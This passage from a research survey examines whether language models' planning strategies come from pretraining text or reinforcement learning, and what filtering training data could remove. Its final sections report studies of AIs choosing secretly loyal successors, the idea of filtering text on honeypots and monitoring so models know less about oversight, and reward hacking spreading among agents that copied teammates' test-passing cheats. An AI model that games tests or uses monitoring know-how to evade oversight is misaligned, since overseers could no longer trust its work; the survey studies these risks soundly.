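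Using these habits more often did not always improve results. Models set subgoals in nearly every answer regardless of their training. On data tables, a version of Qwen trained without the mathematics practice backtracked about as often as the fully trained one but scored lower. The recipe also gave Llama-3.1-8B almost no benefit until Pang and colleagues started from its instruction-tuned version and gave it medium problems before hard ones. Imitating good examples was therefore not enough to make Qwen and Llama respond alike.

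### The case that training only selects

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known argument that reinforcement learning selects among strategies a base model already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds strategies, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts, but if training only makes existing strategies more reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows.

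They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, and tested it repeatedly on the same problems.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families, in programming, and in problems that include pictures. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model given many attempts solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

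A model with hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that the models could solve. The base model used sound reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of its 25 problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where the code has to pass a series of tests.

A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This training added some ability that reinforcement learning on the same base model had not. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so its solutions did not purely reflect human technique.

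Recent work still finds this pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test of Qwen3-14B in which reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more problems in 64 attempts. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes current methods as reinforcing solutions to easier problems at the expense of exploration, and proposes a training method to counter this.

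### How the corpus shapes the selection

Nobody outside the companies that built Qwen and Llama knows exactly what text those models were pretrained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included worked solutions in up to three recognisable formats, two using program code and one using ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems and tracked which format the models used.

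The models quickly switched almost entirely to one format, and most of the improvement came during this change. The format was usually the one that had been most accurate at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second, which was more accurate. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model ended up using that one instead and finished with a lower score.

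The amount of each kind of text in the corpus could therefore determine which method survived, even when a better one was available. The result also depended on model size. After training on the same mixture, the smaller model settled on code and the larger one on ordinary language. These were ways of setting out a solution more than planning strategies, and other models had written all the examples. But a model could similarly settle on a mediocre planning method if its corpus contained far more of that method than of a good one.

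Zhao and colleagues partly prevented the loss of variety by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model. A small model trained this way still gave some answers in ordinary language and did about as well on its first attempt.

### The case that training adds something

Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is weak evidence that a model has a strategy, because success is so rare and someone else would have to find the one good plan among the failures.

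Reliability matters more when a task has many parts. Suppose a task requires five successes in a row, each with the same probability. At 9.9% per step, Qwen's score before training, the whole sequence succeeds about once in 105,000 attempts. At 42.5%, its score after training, it succeeds about once in 72. Making existing skills more reliable can therefore make new combinations of them succeed often enough for later training to reward.

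In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested the most extreme version of the selection view, which says that training only makes a model's already likely outputs more likely. They rewarded some models for correct answers and others only for text that the original model was likely to produce. On a standard mathematics test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 66.9% with rewards for correct answers. With rewards for likely text, it peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because short answers tend to be more probable and training pushed the model towards them. The advantage of rewarding correct answers was clearer on harder problems with a newer model.

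Feedback about success therefore adds information that the base model's preferences don't contain. But the model might only have learned which of its existing strategies worked, rather than learning new ones. Mittal and colleagues refute the claim that confidence explains everything, but their result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' position.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that the two sides have mostly been testing different kinds of problem. In a further experiment with their small models, pretraining covered arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of this length but did not increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, however, the models could solve more problems of that length and more with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 percentage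 points. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

Practice tasks have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough for some attempts to succeed. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's edge of competence. They argue that the standard mathematics and programming tests in studies such as Yue and colleagues' cover material the base models had already learned well, so training had little to add. This is plausible but hard to confirm without knowing what text those models learned from.

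Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language provides stronger evidence of discovery, because their model's shortcuts had never appeared in its training data, though they were built from familiar steps. In both experiments, reinforcement learning extended what the models had learned by prediction well beyond what the base model could reach by repeated attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each student model 256 attempts at a set of mathematics problems to find the limit of its ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ten that the student could barely solve and ten just beyond its ability. The student imitated these solutions, practised by reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process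 twice.

On average across five models, the method raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also chose practice problems to suit each student model, so the teacher's examples may not explain all of the gain. But the result is what one would expect if a few written demonstrations can teach a model an approach it lacked and practice can then make that approach reliable.

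The base model's habits determine where reinforcement learning can begin, and practice can then combine and extend them. The evidence therefore doesn't support the view that reinforcement learning invents strategies from nothing, or that it only picks from a fixed stock. How far practice can go probably depends on the supply of problems that are slightly too hard for the model, which is easier to arrange in arithmetic than in a task like running a conference. These experiments also used short problems with answers a computer could check. Training agents on long tasks is harder because success is rarer and comes later.

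### Learning without human games

AlphaZero is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a machine must start from human habits. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play or advice. It began by playing randomly against itself. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. During training, AlphaZero discovered the 12 openings most popular among human players.

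AlphaZero learned in hours what chess players had worked out over centuries of copying and improving on one another's play. If planning in general could be learned this way, learning from text would at most save time. Several features of AlphaZero and the games it played limit this comparison.

The most important is the built-in search. AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces p, a set of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, a prediction of the result. A separate search procedure, which people designed, then plays out many imagined continuations. It follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and returns an improved set of probabilities, π. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

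(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here z is the actual result. The first part makes the network better at predicting who will win, and the second makes its first impression of a position more like the conclusion of the search.

AlphaZero's network could therefore learn at every move by imitating the search, which usually chose better than the network alone. A language model in ordinary reinforcement learning may get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. In Heyes's terms, AlphaZero produced its own grist (good moves), but people had supplied the mill (the search that looked ahead).

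AlphaZero's search also depended on exact rules. It could examine about 80,000 chess positions a second because those rules determined the result of each move. Nobody can give an agent such rules for suppliers, reviewers and committees, so it would have to learn how they behave, perhaps from text.

AlphaZero also succeeded often enough to learn from its wins. When two equally weak players meet, one of them often wins, so even random play provides useful results. As AlphaZero improved, its opponent improved too, which kept the difficulty about right. A language model that failed at every Sudoku had no successes to reward and no opponent to match the difficulty to its ability.

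Yue and colleagues add that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a chess player. A program can play a valid game of chess by picking legal moves at random, but it will practically never write a correct proof by picking random words. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough for reinforcement learning to work. It may also confine the model to familiar kinds of attempt, because attempts that depart far from its training text are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

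AlphaZero's knowledge of one game also did not transfer to another. Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The search and the training method were reusable, but people designed both. AlphaZero is therefore better evidence that machines can discover knowledge of a game than that they can discover how to plan.

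A fairer counterexample would be a program that learned to plan without human examples or a built-in search. The programs that Brinkmann and colleagues used to seed their populations come closer, since they learned by trial and error alone to accept early losses for later gains. But they played a game of only ten moves and received a score after each move.

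## Whether these strategies carry over to long tasks

Agents now attempt software and research work that would take a person days, so researchers can ask whether the strategies that help with puzzles also help with such long tasks.

### What a long task demands

A series of short tasks is not the same as one long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a long task because each repair exposes new faults that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

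A task like this makes at least four demands that a puzzle such as Countdown mostly doesn't.

| Demand | In organising a conference | Strategy that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the state of the work | Some speakers have confirmed and others have only said "probably" | Keep a written record and reread it before each decision |
| Recovering from surprises | The venue floods | Return to the last decision that still holds and plan again from there |
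| Deciding what to find out | The hotel's cancellation terms matter now, the menu doesn't | Look first for the answer that could change the plan |
| Knowing when to stop | A fourth draft of the programme helps nobody | Set a standard or a cut-off in advance |

Countdown requires backtracking, but the numbers never change on their own, the player has all the information at the start, and a correct answer is easy to recognize. All four strategies in the table are ordinary advice that a model must have read many times, but it may not follow them on the third day of a job.

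### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its "time horizon"), and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h were 16 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

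By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

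The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

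METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents in their own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

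These figures allow a rough check on whether agents fail at a constant rate during a job. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in each half, doubling the job's length would square its chance of success. The October agents would then have finished 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the longer tasks, and the March agents 5%. Both did clearly better, which is some evidence against a constant failure rate, though the estimates are rough. Agents may notice and repair some of their mistakes. Or some jobs may be within an agent's ability throughout while others are beyond it from the start, which fits METR's observation that GPT-5, on tasks near its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers may also hand over a long job only when they expect it to go well.

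The gap between tests and real work is wide at higher standards of reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the requests may have been impossible for anyone, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work.

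### Choosing what to find out

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked closely at one of the four demands. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs. The eight tasks, such as choosing text for pretraining, came from AI research. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task became the standard.

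The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same result, so a model that needs 10 hours when the expert needs 20 scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while OpenAI's older o1 scored 0.07. Leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Improvement in the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has not accelerated in this way.

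Newer models also keep making progress for longer. After the thirtieth hour, 43% of runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Models like o1 tended to settle on their first working solution and adjust its settings.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway unless the program had a bug.

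Some of these missing habits appeared when a model had to think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Opus 5.0 idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then commonly made numerical predictions of results and listed conditions for cancelling an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. Like Schoenfeld's student with her list, the model apparently had a strategy for deciding when to stop that it did not use by default.

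Both models did worse without a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data for checking solutions on four of the tasks, the ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, although with so few tasks neither drop is statistically reliable. In almost every run, both models used the sensible strategy of building their own tests as a substitute, but Opus 5.0 carried it out better. It often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

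Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight directly, by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a baseline that assumes the last score will repeat and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. This ability has improved slowly and steadily, whereas efficiency has recently jumped. Better procedure may therefore explain more of the jump than better foresight, but a small gain in foresight could also save a lot of computing, and nobody has separated the two effects.

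### Why scores don't reveal the source

None of this shows where the strategies came from, because a model that changes one thing at a time would get the same score whether it learned to do so from lab notebooks, reinforcement learning or an earlier model's output.

The timing of the recent acceleration is weak evidence about the role of human writing. The stock of human writing did not change much in December 2025, so something else probably caused the faster progress, such as more reinforcement learning, larger models or more model-written reasoning in the training data. But models may still have learned the basic strategies from people, and practice could then have made those strategies reliable, as it did in the experiments on short problems. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the gains may be a by-product of general improvement, because developers may not yet be training for this skill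 directly.

They also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, others combined or modified published methods, and none contained a component absent from the literature. We would expect this of systems that draw on written techniques, but the human experts did not invent any components either, and 72% of their solutions combined published methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for either group to invent much.

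### Training on records of work

Experiments that change the training data are more informative than scores. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers can add records of agents at work, in which a goal is followed by actions and the result of each action. A model that learns to predict such a record learns two things, because the log-probability of the record splits into two sums:

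log p(record) = Σ log p(action | everything before it) + Σ log p(result | everything before it, including the action).

A model trained on records of actions and their results can learn both what a competent agent does next and how the world responds. An improvement after such training might therefore come entirely from knowledge of the world. Training one copy of the model to predict only the actions and another to predict only the results would help separate the two effects.

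Agent records have an advantage over human writing because they usually contain everything the agent saw before it acted, which leaves less of the hidden knowledge that misled the imitators described by Ortega and colleagues. The records also have a disadvantage as evidence, because the agent was itself a trained model and may have learned its methods through reinforcement learning.

The comparisons with and without added records give mixed results. The software histories that Zeng and colleagues invented barely improved agents, whereas daVinci-Agency's small set of examples, built from chains of real code changes, helped a great deal. These studies used different models and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a chain of real changes shows what people had to revisit, which is closer to what a long task demands.

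A smaller experiment shows more precisely why the content of a record matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained a language model to find the only route through a grid with obstacles, which it read about in words. It practised on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 squares, and the tests went up to 20 by 20. The researchers compared three kinds of training example:

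- the correct moves alone;
- the moves preceded by the correct route, traced backward from the goal;
- the moves preceded by a search, which listed the possible moves from each square and where they led until it reached the goal, and then retraced the route.

When the model had to write a complete route at once, training on the first two kinds failed beyond the sizes seen in training. With the written search it did much better, solving over 40% of grids at complexity 25 by the researchers' measure, although its training had stopped at 15.

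The second kind of example resembles backward planning but omits the hard part, finding the route, since someone who already knows the route can recite it from either end. Only the written search shows how to find one. A model learned to play Countdown in a similar way, from recordings of failed attempts.

Kim and colleagues also found that simple prompting could not elicit this kind of systematic search. That is some evidence against premise 3 for the models of 2024, since their training text surely covered mazes and search methods. A few tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough to teach the search. The grid lacks most features of a long project, however, because nothing in it changes unexpectedly and the model is given the location of every obstacle.

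### From mathematics and code to other work

If models learn general strategies by practising mathematics and programming, they should also improve at tasks they weren't trained on. Pang and colleagues found a similar effect, in which practice on mathematics improved later training across six subjects, but all of their problems were short.

METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several fields outside its main set of tasks, though the horizons themselves differ greatly. We would see similar trends whether a shared ability were improving or developers were training models separately in each field.

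Progress looks weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR added to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such research remains challenging for agents, but describes its findings as tentative.

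These results suggest that gains from checkable problems transfer only partly, but they are less clear about planning strategies. An agent might break a job into sensible parts, check each one, and still produce a useless evaluation because it doesn't know what METR's researchers need. To find out whether the strategies transfer, researchers would have to examine how agents worked as well as what they produced, and compare agents that had practised on mathematics with otherwise identical ones that had not.

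### Planning inside the network

The strategies discussed so far appear in a model's writing or actions. Models also prepare for later words without writing out a plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the network's internal activity. They studied implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions.

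Given the first line of a couplet, a model has to end the second line with a rhyme. Maar and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity at the end of many first lines and calculated the average difference between, say, lines ending in "-ing" and lines ending in "-ight":

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" − average activity for "-ing").

They then added this vector at a single point, before the model had written any of the second line. After a line about a bird's wing, one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Most of the models reached the new rhyme about as often as they normally reached the right one. A similar intervention at the end of a question changed both the answer and the choice of "a" or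 "an" before it.

The vector could have given the model a goal it would not have formed alone, but another of their tests avoids this problem. They took second lines that models had written normally, removed the last word and hid the first line. The models still supplied a suitable rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had already been leading towards it. This held for every model, even the smallest. Hanna and Ameisen had found reliable planning only in a much larger model, but with a different test.

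Base models plan implicitly, so predicting text was enough to produce some ability to look ahead, without any reward for reaching a goal. One plausible reason is that poets plan their rhymes, so the middle of a line contains hints of how it will end, and a model that picks up on them predicts better. Models may therefore learn a little planning from finished text even when it leaves out the planner's thoughts.

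A line of verse is only a few words long, though, and nothing unexpected happens before it ends. Recent models can do considerably more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra this way and estimated that it succeeds half of the time on tasks that take people around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same team had earlier predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. The result shows that models can do a lot of hidden computation, but not how much of it is planning.

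Written plans have advantages over hidden ones for work that lasts days. An agent can reread a written plan after a surprise, correct it, or leave it for a new session without access to the original reasoning. It can also learn to keep written plans by copying people. No model could have copied a hidden mechanism for planning rhymes from a description of it, so the two kinds of planning probably have different origins, even when both come from predicting text.

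### Sliding tiles

The 8-puzzle requires two skills that long tasks also demand, keeping track of the current state and choosing moves that lead toward a goal. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a grid of nine squares, moving one at a time into the empty square, until they are in order. In tests without code or other tools, four models available in 2025 did both poorly. They often attempted illegal moves because they had lost track of the tiles, and they went round in loops. Corrective feedback helped some of them, but many of their solutions were long and indirect. When an outside program supplied only the legal moves at each turn, none of the models solved any puzzles.

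That last result is the most informative because the models still chose badly after the program had removed the illegal moves. They had presumably read many explanations of how to search for a solution, but that was not enough for them to carry out a search themselves over dozens of moves.

These limits applied to the models of that time. Even without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra did much better on every puzzle in its test and on other tasks whose steps build on one another. Those puzzles made it similarly hard for a model to keep track of its place, though they were not necessarily sliding-tile puzzles.

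The ban on tools also made the 8-puzzle harder than it would be for a working agent. Only 181,440 arrangements are reachable from any starting position, so a short program can search them all almost instantly. Codex has already turned the rules of a game into a program that plays well. An agent that writes such a program has still planned well, since it has recognised that it would lose track of the tiles and found a way to avoid remembering them.

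## What filtering the training text would remove

Data filtering means removing chosen kinds of text from the corpus before training. If premise 5 is right, a developer could use it to make a model worse at planning. They might want this because an agent that plans well for its users could also plan ways around their rules. Researchers have mostly tested filtering on two targets that differ from planning strategies: hazardous scientific knowledge, where it worked well, and writing about how AI systems behave, where it worked less well.

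### Hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left.

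The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they rated each answer separately instead of comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

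However, the filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions when each came with a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave biology intact. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the most effective version of the method replaced each one with a placeholder.

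The effect of filtering grew with model size. Removing tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead left it level with an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Both methods left the model near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing tokens slightly lowered its biology scores and did not affect its scores on subjects further from medicine.

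Filtering by document is weaker partly because useful fragments appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short French quotations in English pages.

### Writing about AI systems

Novels, news stories and research papers describe many AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

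The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed the 9.3% of the pretraining data that discussed AI or portrayed menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model chose between building a successor that followed its developers' goals and building one that was secretly loyal to the model itself. The table shows how often each version of the model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

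| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook column shows that the benefit of good examples carried over to other questions. Good examples also helped much more than filtering. After the same post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on good examples scored about four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

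These models only chose between two written options. They did not act over many steps, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs and measure how much the results varied by chance.

### Neither a fact nor a tendency

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can show a propensity without having any specific knowledge. They had in mind studies by Maini and others and by Li and others, in which removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour.

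A model has to learn planning strategies from somewhere, as it does knowledge, but strategies are much less precise. Even if a model has never read the advice to work backward from a deadline, it might infer the method from many timetables, whereas it can't easily work out what a particular mutation does without having read about it.

A model may also be able to use a strategy, such as checking its work, but seldom do so. Filtering could make the model use the strategy less often without removing the ability. The filtered model would then plan poorly in ordinary tests, but a short cue in the prompt would restore its performance.

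A classifier would also struggle to identify the text that teaches planning. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that theirs identifies text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. The two probably overlap a good deal for medicine but much less for planning. A classifier may select a management book that uses the word "strategy" on every page but teaches very little about planning, and miss a debugging thread that never uses the word but shows someone forming a plan, testing it and giving it up.

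### How much would slip through

A hypothetical calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, 1 in 200 shows explicit planning, and a filter catches 95% of those:

10 billion × 1/200 = 50 million documents with explicit planning;

50 million × 5% = 2.5 million that the filter misses.

All three inputs are invented, and even if they were right, we could not infer from the 2.5 million how well the filtered model could plan.

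The 2.5 million documents are only about 0.025% of the corpus. In the small arithmetic experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, a skill did not carry over to a new setting that made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, so the filter might work. But at 1,000 tokens each, the documents would hold 2.5 billion tokens, about 300 times as much as the habit-rich text that helped Llama learn from reinforcement learning, though Llama was trained on that text in concentrated form. Tice and colleagues list a related question as open, whether a fixed amount of text is enough to influence a model's tendencies regardless of the model's size.

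The filter would tend to miss documents that describe planning in unusual words. Those documents might still cover every common strategy, or the filter might remove nearly every example of one strategy and few examples of another.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the token labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Their document classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents with wrongly flagged ones, yet filtering with it achieved only the thirtyfold slowdown. They also warn that very capable models might learn from the few examples that slip through, although filtering became more effective as models got larger over the range they tested.

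The filter would also remove text it should have kept. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the other 9.95 billion documents, it would delete 199 million, about four times the number of planning documents it correctly removed.

The calculation also counts only explicit planning. A conference website with a list of deadlines would pass the filter because it contains no explicit reasoning, yet training on the list still favours learning to count back from a date. Deleting individual tokens wouldn't solve this, because a filter could remove the sentence "we counted back from June" and leave the dates, which reflect the same reasoning. To remove every trace of planning, a developer would have to delete most records of what people have done on purpose.

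### What the filter would cost

If filtering left a general assistant unable to plan, nearly all its users would notice, because programming, research and booking travel all require planning, whereas few would notice if it lacked knowledge about weaponising a virus. A filter also can't remove only the harmful uses of planning, because the steps for working backward from a goal are the same whether the goal is to organise a conference or commit a burglary.

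The studies of hazardous knowledge avoided this problem by choosing narrow targets, but when Rathi and Radford set their filter to remove more text, performance fell on non-medical text too. They suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users an unfiltered one. That makes sense for knowledge of virology, which few people need, but a public model that plans badly would have little commercial value as an agent.

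A narrower filter might avoid most of the loss of capability. Rathi and Radford propose removing writing about how developers test and monitor models, such as explanations of "honeypots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Tice and colleagues note that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help it infer when someone is watching. This text is closer to hazardous knowledge than to planning strategy. A model trained without it could still plan, but if it planned against its developers, it would know less about how they test and monitor models.

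### What practice could bring back

Reinforcement learning might restore a strategy that a filter had removed. Training on 300 million tokens failed to restore the dangerous biology, but this is weak evidence against the possibility, because a model can learn from practice on puzzles that going back after a dead end helps, but not what a mutation does. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language, and it found shortcuts that had never appeared in its pretraining data.

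How well a filter worked would depend on how common the strategy was before filtering. For the earlier training run of 256,000 attempts, we can assume, purely for illustration, that removing 95% of the relevant text makes successful use of a strategy 95% rarer.

| Successful use before filtering | After filtering | Expected successes in the run | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 13 | practically zero |
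| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.13 | 88% |

On these numbers, training would still find successes to reward for a common strategy, but probably none for a strategy that was already rare before filtering. The common strategies would include most of those people often write about, such as checking one's work. The rare ones might include methods for keeping a project going for weeks, which few texts record in full. Filtering could therefore delay long-term planning more than short-term planning. But training on easier tasks can make the parts of a rare strategy common before a task requires the whole strategy, and developers have strong reasons to train agents this way.

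### What a prompt or another agent could supply

A filtered model could also get a strategy from its prompt. Agents in *SkillsBench* followed written methods they had not devised, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used biology from their prompts that they had not learned in training. A planning strategy is easier to supply than either, since it can be as short as "start from the deadline and work backward." The model would need enough general ability to follow the strategy, but removing that ability too would leave the model with little use.

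Agents that work in teams can learn methods from one another without any person supplying them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads this way, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

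In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the next, agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

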